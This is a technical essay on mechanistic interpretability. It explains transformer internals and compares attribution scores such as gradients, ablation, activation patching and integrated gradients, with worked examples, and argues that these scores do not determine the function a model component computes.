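# Attribution Scores and Functional Descriptions in Mechanistic Interpretability: What Gradients Between Model Components Reveal

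## Background: activations, layers and derivatives in a transformer

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain, step by step, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Most current work concerns transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. On any input, a transformer computes a very large number of intermediate numbers and vectors, called activations. An activation is upstream of another if it comes earlier in the computation, and downstream if it comes later. An attribution score is a single number that measures how strongly an upstream activation influenced a downstream one on a given input. A functional description specifies the mapping from upstream activations to the downstream value, and it has to predict that value over a stated range of inputs.

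In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer language model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the model assigned 65% probability to "basketball". They found units that were active on Michael Jordan and other celebrities, and downstream units related to basketball. Activity in the celebrity units raised activity in the basketball units, which made the output "basketball" more likely and "football" less likely.

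If one "basketball" unit has an activation of 5 on this prompt, and 3 of that 5 came from one "Michael Jordan" unit, then 3 is an attribution score (the numbers are invented). The score doesn't give the rule the model uses to compute the basketball unit's activation, so nobody can tell from it what that unit would do if the prompt named Michael Smith, or if the Michael Jordan unit were twice as active.

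The rule may well involve more than adding up evidence. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied how a language model produces an athlete's sport from the two tokens of the athlete's name. A model should associate Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan with basketball without doing the same for a "Michael Duncan", so it has to use the first name and surname in combination.

### The parts of a transformer

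A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It starts by looking up a vector for each token in a table, the embedding matrix. From then on it keeps one running vector per token position, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) has the update for one layer in its usual form, which in words is

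new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output.

The attention part moves information between token positions. It consists of several heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs independently. Each head has weight matrices that turn the stream at every position into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. For position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at each position j up to and including i, and divides by the square root of the number of entries in those vectors. It then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the numbers and rescales them to sum to one. The resulting weights A(i,j) are the attention pattern. With two positions and scaled dot products of 2 and 0, the weights come out at 0.88 and 0.12. The head then adds up the value vectors with these weights and multiplies by an output matrix:

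head output at i = Σ_j A(i,j) · x(j) · W_V · W_O

Here x(j) is the stream at position j, W_V is the value matrix and W_O is the output matrix. Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head reads from is separable from what information it reads. In the basketball prompt, a head at the last token, "of", might have a large weight on "Jordan". The queries and keys determine that weight, while W_V and W_O determine what the head copies from that position.

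The MLP part (for multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) works on each position separately, after the attention output is added to the stream. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, called its pre-activation, and passes this through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero; GELU is a smoothed version of it. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds it to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries.

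Modern models also normalise the stream before each attention and MLP part. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, then scales and shifts each entry by learned constants (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). A newer variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

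After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a number called its logit. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities, such as the 65% for "basketball".

Some of these steps are linear and some are not, and much of what follows depends on which. A function is linear if doubling the input doubles the output and if the output for a sum of inputs is the sum of the separate outputs. (Many steps also add a constant, which shifts the output but leaves the slopes alone.)

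| Step | Linear? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, unembedding, adding to the stream | Yes | Matrix multiplication and addition |
| Computing queries, keys, values and pre-activations from the normalised stream | Yes | Matrix multiplication |
| Mixing values under a fixed attention pattern | Yes | Weighted sum with constant weights |
| Computing the attention pattern | No | Queries multiply keys, and a softmax follows |
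| Neuron activation function | No | ReLU has a kink at zero, GELU a bend near it |
| Normalisation | No | The divisor depends on the stream: doubling the stream leaves the result practically unchanged |
| Final softmax | No | Exponentials with a shared divisor |

An attention head mixes values linearly, but the head as a whole is nonlinear because its attention pattern and its values both depend on the residual stream.

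### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Neurons are the obvious units to try first, although the "units" in the basketball example were not neurons. There is also a mathematical reason to start with them. In a purely linear network, one could rotate the hidden layer and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the output, so no single axis would have a particular meaning. An activation function that acts on each neuron separately breaks this symmetry. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are more likely than arbitrary directions to have a meaning of their own.

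Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The Google DeepMind team found a neuron that was more active on baseball players than on other athletes. It separated the two groups with a ROC AUC of 89.3%, where 50% is chance. On Wikipedia text, the same neuron responded to the word "External" in "External Links". A common explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions by spreading each concept over many neurons, provided that few concepts are active at once.

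Researchers therefore look for features, interpretable units that usually correspond to a direction in activation space and are active on few inputs. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network trained on a model's activations. Its encoder maps an activation vector to a much longer list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector from that list. Each entry in the list corresponds to one feature, and training pushes most entries to zero on any one input.

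A transcoder has the same architecture as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce that layer's output. Researchers can therefore use its features in place of the neurons when they trace influence. This helps because sparse autoencoder features often depend on a large number of neurons. The Alignment Forum post *case studies in reverse engineering sparse autoencoder* explains that understanding how the model computes such a feature means analysing a nonlinear function of thousands of neuron activations. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. The "Michael Jordan" and "basketball" units are features of this kind.

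Both tools are approximate, and their errors are large. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers inserted a sparse dictionary with 16 million features into GPT-4. The model's language-modelling loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of their 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, on which the original model was more than 80% confident.

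The case against using neurons as the unit of analysis is also less settled than it was. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons form as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders do, and they built a gradient-based tracing method that works directly on neurons. Questions of strength and function arise for pairs of neurons as they do for pairs of features, so choosing a unit answers neither. Sharkey and colleagues make the related point that dictionaries in general break up the activations entering and leaving a mechanism but do not describe the mechanism itself.

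### Derivatives, gradients and Jacobians

Most attribution scores start from a derivative. The derivative of a function at a point is its slope there, which is the change in output divided by a very small change in input. A function with several inputs has one slope per input, and the list of these slopes is called the gradient. If the function also has several outputs, the slopes form a table called the Jacobian, with one row per output and one column per input.

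The Google DeepMind post contains a small function that works as an example. Let a be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if the surname is Jordan and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can detect the full name by computing

u = ReLU(a + b − 1),

which is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 when either is missing. Now let a and b take values in between, as activations do. At the point a = 1, b = 1 the neuron is in its sloping part, and raising a to 1.1 raises u to 1.1. The slope with respect to a is therefore 1. The same holds for b, so the gradient is (1, 1). Add a second, linear output, v = 2a − b. Its gradient is (2, −1), and the Jacobian of the pair at this point is

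| | slope in a | slope in b |
|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 1 |
| v | 2 | −1 |

The row for v is the same at every point because v is linear, but the row for u holds only where a + b is greater than 1.

A gradient can be used to predict the output after the inputs change. The prediction, a first-order Taylor approximation, is the old output plus the sum of each slope times the change in its input. At a = 1, b = 1, where u is 1, it correctly predicts that removing the surname (b = 0) lowers u to 0. For removing both names it predicts −1, but the true value is 0. At a = 0.4, b = 0.3, the neuron is off and both slopes are zero, so the gradient predicts that raising both inputs to 1 will leave u at 0, but u actually rises to 1.

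A slope describes how a function behaves near one point. How far from that point the description holds depends on the function and can't be read from the slope. Ameisen and colleagues compare the simplified model they build for each prompt to a Taylor approximation, because it matches the original model at that prompt but can diverge from it further away. Gradients are still popular because they take little compute. One backward pass through the network gives the slope of a chosen output with respect to every upstream activation.

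### Decompose, describe, validate

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. Researchers go back a step when one fails. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are decomposition methods. In the basketball example, they supply the two features but not yet the relation between them.

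The question of strength arises in the second step, forming a hypothesis, for which attribution is one of several tools. Another tool is to collect the inputs on which a feature is most active and look for what they have in common. Attribution improves on this in one respect, because it is meant to identify causes, while a collection of examples shows only correlation. A high score from the Michael Jordan feature to the basketball feature is a good reason to suspect that the model uses the first to compute the second.

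Answering the question of function requires a description precise enough to test in the third step. Sharkey and colleagues list several such tests. A researcher can use the description to predict a component's activation on new inputs, to predict the downstream effects of an intervention, or to build a replacement part by hand and see whether the network still works. They complain that the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions.

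Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the Michael Jordan features and saw a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a smaller effect on the separate group of features for "sport". This result supports their account of which features mattered on this prompt, but it does not establish what the basketball features would do for other names. In a joint review by researchers from several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call graphs of such attributions "execution traces" because a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but cannot directly show how it computes x + y.

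The Google DeepMind team tested the functional hypothesis that the map from names to sports is linear. If it were, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would add up to the same total as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because both pairs contain the same four names. In most of the MLP layers they examined, the outputs went 60 to 70% of the way towards breaking this equality completely. This is strong evidence against a linear rule, but it doesn't identify the right one. The team had narrowed the lookup down to five MLP layers that recalled the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes, but judged that it had mostly failed to reverse-engineer how those layers did this.

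## Attribution scores: how strongly one activation influences another

If a downstream activation f, such as the basketball feature, were a weighted sum of the activations x_1, …, x_d of an earlier layer, the contribution of x_j would be its weight times its value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that people debug linear models by looking at these products. A nonlinear network has no fixed weight for each x_j, and the substitutes for it disagree even on functions of one variable.

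### Six scores on one function

A useful test case is f(x) = min(1, x), which has slope 1 up to x = 1 and is flat after that. Sundararajan and colleagues write it as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), so a network can build it from one neuron. Say x = 2 on the current input, and the baseline, which represents the activation being absent, is x = 0. Changing only x from 0 to 2 raises f from 0 to 1.

The plain gradient is the slope ∂f/∂x_j at the current activations. Here it is 0, because f is flat at x = 2. That is the correct score if the question is whether a small change to x would change f.

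Gradient times activation is x_j · ∂f/∂x_j. It is the analogue of weight times value, and for a linear f it equals the true contribution. An activation that is zero on this input scores zero whatever its gradient. On the test case the score is 2 × 0 = 0, even though x accounts for the entire output.

Ablation doesn't use slopes. The researcher sets x_j to its baseline value x′_j, reruns the computation and takes the difference:

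ablation effect = f(x) − f(x with x_j set to x′_j)

For the test case, this is f(2) − f(0) = 1. The difference measures how removing x_j affects f when the other activations in its layer stay fixed.

Activation patching generalises ablation by taking the replacement value from another run of the model. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* illustrates the usual set-up with two prompts for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right continuation becomes "John". The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run, and measures how far the logit difference between the two names moves towards its clean value. Processing common to both prompts, such as predicting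 that a name comes next, does not affect the comparison.

A large effect means that this activation alone can flip the answer. Nanda considers that stronger evidence than the reverse experiment, in which a corrupted activation breaks a clean run, because the reverse shows only that the activation mattered. On the test function, patching x = 2 into a run with x = 0 gives an effect of 1. Patching x = 2 into a run with x = 3 gives 0, because f is 1 at both values.

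Each patch takes a forward pass, which adds up quickly. Attribution patching replaces the patch with a first-order estimate:

attribution patching score = (clean x_j − corrupted x_j) · slope of the metric in x_j on the corrupted run

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute this for every activation in the model. In Nanda's example, GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. The estimate takes about as much compute as four forward passes, so patching takes 30,000 times as much. On the test function, the estimate can overstate the effect or miss it entirely. If the corrupted run has x = 0 and the clean run x = 2, the slope is 1 and the score is 2, double the true effect. With the two runs swapped, the slope and the score are both 0, although the true effect is −1. Nanda recommends using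 the method to find candidates, which researchers can then check with real patches.

Integrated gradients use the average slope between baseline and actual value, so the result doesn't hang on the slope at either end:

integrated gradient of x_j = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂x_j at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, all upstream activations move together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values. In the test case, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1. In practice, a sum over k points approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues say k is usually between 20 and 300.

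| Score | What it measures | min(1, x) at x = 2 | Passes for all pairs between two layers of d features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect per unit of a tiny change | 0 | d backward |
| Gradient times activation | Contribution if the current slope held all the way down to zero | 0 | d backward |
| Ablation | Effect of removing one activation | 1 | d forward, or d² for effects on the loss |
| Activation patching | Effect of swapping in a value from another run | 1 (other run at x = 0) | As for ablation |
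| Attribution patching | Linear estimate of the patching effect | 2 or 0, depending on which run supplies the slope | d backward |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the change since the baseline | 1 | About k · d backward |

Ablation sets one upstream feature to its baseline and recomputes the next layer. This shows the effect on all d downstream features at once, so d forward passes cover every pair. Measuring how much each connection matters for the model's final loss takes d² passes, because the connections have to be altered one at a time. With 1,000 features per layer and 50 integration points, that is a million forward passes, compared with about 50,000 backward passes for integrated gradients. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because those integrated gradients measure influence on the downstream features, not on the loss. For a single pair, ablation always takes less computation.

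Ablation and integrated gradients both gave 1 on the test case, which has one input, but they can differ when there are several. The full-name neuron from the previous section, ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1), drops from 1 to 0 when either name is missing, so the ablation effect is 1 for each name, and the two effects add up to twice the neuron's value. Gradient times activation also gives 1 for each name. Integrated gradients assign 0.5 to each, because on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) the neuron is off for the first half and has slope 1 in both inputs for the second.

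### The axioms and the straight path

The usual way to argue for one set of scores over another, such as 0.5 and 0.5 or 1 and 1, is to list properties that any attribution should have and show that only one method has them all. Economists developed this approach for splitting the cost of a joint project among its participants. *Interpretability*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses this approach with five axioms to defend integrated gradients as a score between hidden layers.

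| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function from the upstream to the downstream layer get the same scores |
| Completeness | The scores of all upstream activations add up to f(x) − f(x′) |
| Sensitivity | An activation on which f does not depend at all scores zero |
| Linearity | If f is a weighted sum of two functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores |
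| Consistency under coordinate change | If one rotates the axes of the upstream layer until one axis points along the activation vector (measured from the baseline), that axis gets the whole score and the others get zero |

Ablation fails completeness on the full-name neuron, where its effects add up to 2. Gradient times activation fails it there too, and on min(1, x), where it assigns a score of 0 although f changes by 1. Sundararajan and colleagues have a further requirement, which they also call sensitivity. If the input differs from the baseline in only one activation and the output differs too, that activation must get a non-zero score. The gradient violates this requirement on min(1, x).

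Integrated gradients belong to a family of path methods, which move the upstream activations from the baseline to their actual values along some route in many small steps. Each step adds to every activation's score the slope of f with respect to that activation times the distance the activation moved. For a reasonably smooth f, the scores add up to the total change in f whichever route is taken, so completeness holds for the entire family, but how the total is divided among the activations depends on the route. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) illustrates this with f = x_1 · x_2, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The score of x_1 is the area under the route, and the score of x_2 is the area above it. The diagonal route gives each a score of 0.5, while raising x_1 all the way before raising x_2 gives x_1 a score of 0 and x_2 a score of 1.

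The Apollo post starts from a theorem that Friedman published in economics in 2004. The post interprets the theorem to mean that any method satisfying the first four axioms is a path method, or a weighted average of path methods, using only paths along which no activation reverses direction. The fifth axiom then has to rule out every path except the straight one.

The direction of the line from x′ to x is the main axis. The straight route never moves sideways, so every direction perpendicular to the main axis gets a score of zero, for any f. Any other route leaves the line and later returns. If f grows along the main axis and falls off steeply to either side, the output drops as the route leaves the line and recovers as it returns. By then the route is further along the axis, where f is larger, so the recovery outweighs the drop and some sideways direction gets a positive score, although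 the axiom requires zero. Averaging over several such routes doesn't remove the violation, because none of them produces a negative sideways score to cancel the positive ones.

(The argument keeps the route fixed and only changes the axes used to describe it. If one chose a new route after rotating the axes, again without reversals, the axiom would exclude nothing. The sideways coordinates start and end at the same value, so a route without reversals could not move sideways at all.)

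Apollo Research justify the fifth axiom by arguing that hidden layers have no obvious privileged axes. A score that depends on an arbitrary choice of axes can be misleading, for instance because it takes the network out of the subspace where its activations usually lie. This argument is persuasive for the residual stream but weaker for MLP neurons, whose activation function singles out particular axes, and for sparse dictionary features, which researchers use because they believe those directions are special.

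### The dispute over uniqueness

Arguments of this kind have failed before. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and the sensitivity axiom in the table. They also claimed that, among path methods, only the one using a straight line preserves symmetry, meaning that two activations always get equal scores if they have interchangeable roles in f, equal values and equal baselines.

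The Shapley value is an alternative to integrated gradients that averages over many paths. It is computed by switching the activations from baseline to actual value one at a time, recording how much f changes at each switch, and averaging each activation's change over all possible orders. For min(x_1, x_2) at (1, 3) with baseline zero, integrated gradients assign the whole change to x_1, the smaller input that determines the output, while the Shapley value is 0.5 for each. The 2017 paper calls a preference between these results "somewhat subjective". The practical problem it raises with the Shapley value is that the number of orders grows as the factorial of the number of activations.

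Lerma and Lucas refuted the claim about symmetry with a counterexample. The symmetry condition only applies when two activations share both their value and their baseline, so they constructed a rule for choosing paths that gives a straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. They admit the rule is artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines. They also found that completeness needs a stronger assumption than the 2017 paper made. For max(x_1, x_2), the slopes do not exist anywhere on the line x_1 = x_2, so the integral from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is undefined. Completeness holds if f is Lipschitz continuous (its steepness has an upper limit) and has slopes almost everywhere along the path.

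A year later, *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) refuted the other claim. Friedman's theorem is about dividing costs, so it assumes that the total never falls when somebody demands more and that nobody pays a negative share. Neither assumption holds for neural networks, because a network's output can fall as an activation grows and attributions can be negative. Once negative scores are allowed, routes that double back on themselves also satisfy the four axioms, and no average of one-way routes reproduces their scores. The paper repaired the result by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no activation get a negative score if moving any activation from its baseline towards its actual value never lowers f. With this axiom, Friedman's theorem holds for smooth networks and, under some technical conditions,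 for networks with ReLU.

The Apollo argument uses the same theorem, so it has the same gap. The post concludes from four axioms that only one-way routes remain, but this doesn't follow without non-decreasing positivity or something similar. The gap looks easy to close, since the extra axiom is mild and integrated gradients satisfy it, but the number of axioms is then six.

Integrated gradients now have several sound characterisations. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that among one-way path methods, only the straight line both preserves symmetry and is unaffected by a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. It also proves that integrated gradients are the only method that divides every product of powers in proportion to the exponents and respects limits of polynomial approximations. For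 f = x_1^100 · x_2 at (2, 2), with baseline zero, they assign 100/101 of the output to x_1, whereas the Shapley value splits it equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn still think it unlikely that there is a single best method, since in cost sharing no method can have every desirable property. The axioms are therefore a reason to prefer integrated gradients to the extent that a user cares about those particular properties.

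### Two objections

One commenter under the Apollo post, while stressing low confidence, rejected the approach on more basic grounds, asking why anyone should care about the slope at the baseline, whether that is zero or the dataset mean. In the test case, all of the score of 1 comes from slopes between x = 0 and x = 1. If x always lies between 1.5 and 3 on real text, f never changes, but integrated gradients still give x a score of 1.

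With a single input, ablation to zero has the same problem, so the objection is to the baseline. With several inputs, the problem is more serious because the slopes along the path determine how credit is divided among them. Those slopes are measured with all the activations scaled down together, in combinations the model may never produce on any text.

The commenter also objected to completeness, which they considered unnecessary and impossible to achieve in any sensible way. They extended this objection to attribution in general, including the attribution of decisions. Someone replying for the authors asked whether the scepticism covered Shapley values too, and defended completeness as a form of normalisation, because unbounded scores are hard to see as attributions. They also pointed out that the post's title calls integrated gradients a "decent" method, not the correct one.

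For the full-name neuron, completeness requires the two names' scores to add up to 1, so by symmetry each gets 0.5. But removing either name lowers the neuron's activation by 1, not 0.5. Completeness is useful for dividing an activation into shares to see which few features account for most of it. For predicting the effect of an intervention, the commenter seems right that it is better to drop completeness and use ablation.

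### The choice of baseline

Every score in the table except the plain gradient compares the current activation with an alternative, called the baseline, even if that baseline is an implicit zero. Changing the baseline can change the score. For min(1, x) at x = 2, integrated gradients give 1 with baseline 0, 0.5 with baseline 0.5, and 0 with baseline 1. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the same point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, using x_1 · x_2 at (1, 1). The scores are 0.5 and 0.5 with baseline (0, 0), and 0 and 1 with baseline (1, 0). Both results are correct, because each measures the change from a different baseline.

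The baseline is supposed to represent absence, but zero often doesn't. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model with blood sugar among its inputs. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but with a zero baseline, a patient at that level gets a score of zero for blood sugar because the level equals the baseline. Image models have the same problem with black pixels when the baseline is a black image.

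A baseline of zero is easier to defend for sparse features, since a feature that is active on few inputs is zero most of the time. Biases, the constants that a layer adds, are still a problem even there, and Apollo Research asks whether their baseline should also be zero. The group developed its use of the method for *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), which treats the bias as one more upstream activation, so that a layer with zero input has zero output.

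Treating the bias as an input that also starts at zero can change the scores considerably. The full-name neuron is then ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − c), where c is the bias input and equals 1. If all three inputs move from zero to one in a straight line, the neuron stays in its sloping part, and the scores are 1 for each name and −1 for the bias, instead of the earlier 0.5 for each name. The saturating function becomes min(c, x), and at c = 1, x = 2 the bias gets the full score of 1 while x gets 0. For a ReLU layer in this form, integrated gradients are identical to gradient times activation. Bushnaq and colleagues use this to skip the integral for such layers, and also for GELU layers, where it is an approximation. Integrated gradients handle saturation, which is their main advantage, only if the bias stays at its real value.

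The dataset mean is another common baseline, but it has a consistency problem between layers. Suppose f(x) = min(1, x), and x is 0 on half of inputs and 2 on the other half. The mean of x is 1, and f(1) = 1, but the mean of f is 0.5. On an input with x = 2, f is 0.5 above its mean, but the scores measured from the mean of x add up to f(2) − f(1) = 0. A zero baseline can fail in a similar way because a sigmoid, a common activation function, equals 0.5 at zero. Apollo Research say they have no principled way to choose a baseline.

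One partial remedy is to use many baselines. The expected gradients method draws baselines from a distribution, such as the activations on other inputs, and averages the resulting scores. Lundstrom and colleagues show that these averages add up to f(x) minus the mean of f over the baselines. In the example, the baselines 0 and 2 give scores of 1 and 0, so the average is 0.5, which is how far f(x) is above the mean. Averaging therefore solves the mismatch between layers, but it requires more gradient evaluations. The researcher must still choose a distribution, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* asks whether averaging only postpones the problem.

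Patching makes the choice of baseline explicit, because the baseline is the activation from the other prompt. In the example with John and Mary, the score measures how much this activation affects the model's likelihood of predicting one name rather than the other. A different second prompt would give a different score.

### Averaging over a dataset

All of these scores belong to one input. Somebody looking for circuits usually wants one number per pair of features, covering many inputs, and the obvious choice is the mean. But attributions have signs. If an upstream feature raises a downstream one by 3 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 3 on the other half, the mean is 0, and the pair looks unconnected. Apollo Research first tried to apply integrated gradients to measures of a feature's size over the whole dataset, and found counterexamples there as well, including this kind of cancellation.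 They settled on the root mean square (RMS):

E_j = √( mean over inputs of (attribution of x_j)² )

Squaring removes the signs, so the pair in the example scores 3. For transformers, Bushnaq and colleagues also average over the token positions of the downstream feature. At each of these positions, they sum the contributions from all upstream positions before squaring, so contributions of opposite sign from two earlier tokens can still cancel.

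The RMS loses completeness, as the post acknowledges, so the averaged scores no longer add up to anything in particular. It also loses the sign, so excitation and inhibition look alike. And it can't distinguish a steady influence from a rare one. A feature that contributes 3 on every input, a feature that alternates between 3 and −3, and a feature that contributes 30 on one input in a hundred and nothing otherwise all have an RMS of 3. For well-chosen features, the post reports no obviously important connection whose average was zero.

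Bushnaq and colleagues used the score to build an interaction graph, with features as nodes and RMS scores as connections. They removed the smallest connections first and counted how many a network needed to keep its performance, a test that works only if the score is a good guide to importance. Their method also chose the features, aiming to make the connections sparse. On an image classifier, these features needed fewer connections than principal components did, and the graphs also helped to interpret a small transformer that does modular addition. On two language models, GPT-2 Small and the tiny Tinystories-1M, connections stayed relatively dense and the features were no easier to interpret. That result is weak evidence about integrated gradients themselves, because features that don't match the model's own would produce a dense graph under any score.

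Another commenter on the Apollo post doubted that averaging was a good idea, since some phenomena occur only in particular cases and disappear in an average. The reply was that a single input is not enough to find features. On one input, the direction in a layer that matters for the output is trivially the direction of the activation vector itself, so every input would yield its own "feature". It takes many inputs to see how a network reuses a small set of directions. According to the reply, rare connections can still be counted if the threshold is low enough that a sizeable effect on a handful of inputs passes it. Such a threshold was enough for the authors because they wanted to find modules, not describe what an interaction computes.

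## Functional descriptions, and why scores do not determine them

The full-name neuron has integrated gradients of 0.5 for "Michael" and 0.5 for "Jordan". A neuron that averaged the two inputs would get the same scores, but it would be half active for Michael Smith, while the full-name neuron would be off. A researcher therefore has to state the function itself to say which neuron a model contains.

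### The parts of a functional description

| Part | What it fixes | For the full-name neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The upstream activations that the rule uses | a ("Michael") and b ("Jordan") |
| Output | The downstream activation | u |
| Domain | The range of inputs for which the rule should hold | All a and b between 0 and 1 |
| Rule | How to get the output from the inputs | ReLU(a + b − 1) |
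| Tolerated error | How far off a prediction may be | 0 |

The domain and the tolerated error are easy to leave out, but without them nobody can tell whether two descriptions disagree. For example, if a and b are only ever 0 or 1, the rule u = ab agrees with the neuron on all four combinations, so the two are the same function on that domain. If a and b can also take values in between, the two differ most at a = b = 1/2, where the neuron gives 0 and the product gives 1/4. The product is still a correct description of the neuron if the tolerated error is at least 1/4.

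"Function" here means a mathematical function, not a purpose. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the heart's role in pumping blood as an example of explaining something by its functional role, and adds that interpretability researchers ultimately want a mechanistic explanation. The label "basketball feature" describes a role but doesn't specify how active the feature will be for Michael Smith.

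### From formulas to sentences

The most exact description is a formula in the weights. For a feature after an MLP layer, it would be a weighted sum of thousands of neuron outputs, each of which applies an activation function to its own weighted sum. This formula is correct on every input because it is the network's own computation, but it is as long as the weights and about as hard to understand.

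A full input-output table is exact on the inputs it lists, but its size doubles with each binary input, from 4 rows for two inputs to 1,048,576 for 20. Listing continuous activations requires rounding them, which introduces error. A table also gives no basis for predicting a missing row.

An algorithm is a procedure that a person can follow. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives an early example from the 1990s, in which Giles and colleagues studied a recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time. They sorted its hidden activations into discrete states and described its decisions as a finite-state automaton, a set of states with rules that give the next state from the current state and the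 input symbol. The automaton ignores any differences between activation vectors in the same state.

The loosest description is a sentence, such as "this neuron responds to the full name Michael Jordan". It doesn't specify the neuron's output for a = 0.7 and b = 0.6, and two readers might disagree about whether it covers "M. Jordan". A readable description has to be somewhat loose. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), which proposes axioms for judging such descriptions, treats any human-understandable version of a network's algorithm as necessarily simplified.

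### Three tests

A good description predicts the output on inputs that were not used to write it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals.

A functional description should also predict the results of interventions, which is a stricter test. If "Michael" and "Jordan" always occur together in the data, the rule u = a predicts every natural input perfectly. But if we set b to 0 and leave a at 1, the rule predicts 1 and the neuron gives 0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include both causal content and falsifiability in their definition of the field. An intervention can fall outside the description's stated domain, though. If a description covers values between 0 and 1, a wrong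 prediction at b = −3 doesn't count against it.

Finally, a description has to be shorter than the weights. Without this requirement, the network would be the best description of itself, since it passes both prediction tests perfectly, and we would understand it no better than before.

### Functions with the same scores

The table compares five functions of the two names. Each pair of numbers gives the scores of a and b, in that order, for the input a = b = 1 with baseline 0. The last two columns show the functions' outputs at other inputs.

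| Function | Integrated gradients | Gradient | Ablation effect | Output at a = 1, b = 0 | Output at a = b = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ab | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| (a + b)/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| min(1, a + b) | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a + b − 2ab | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The neuron and the product require both names, the average rises with each name, and min(1, a + b) reaches 1 with either name alone. Integrated gradients assigns 1/2 to each name in all four cases. All four functions rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input and treat a and b alike, so completeness and symmetry allow no other answer. The scores therefore can't distinguish "and" from "or", and this follows from the same axioms that are used to justify the method.

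Gradients and ablations do better, since either one distinguishes the average from min(1, a + b), and both of these from the neuron and the product. Neither distinguishes the neuron from the product, because the two functions have the same slopes at (1, 1) and the same values when one name is missing. All three kinds of score are therefore the same for both functions. The difference only matters if the upstream features can be partly active, as sparse features usually can. When both are at half strength, the neuron gives nothing and the product gives a quarter of its full output.

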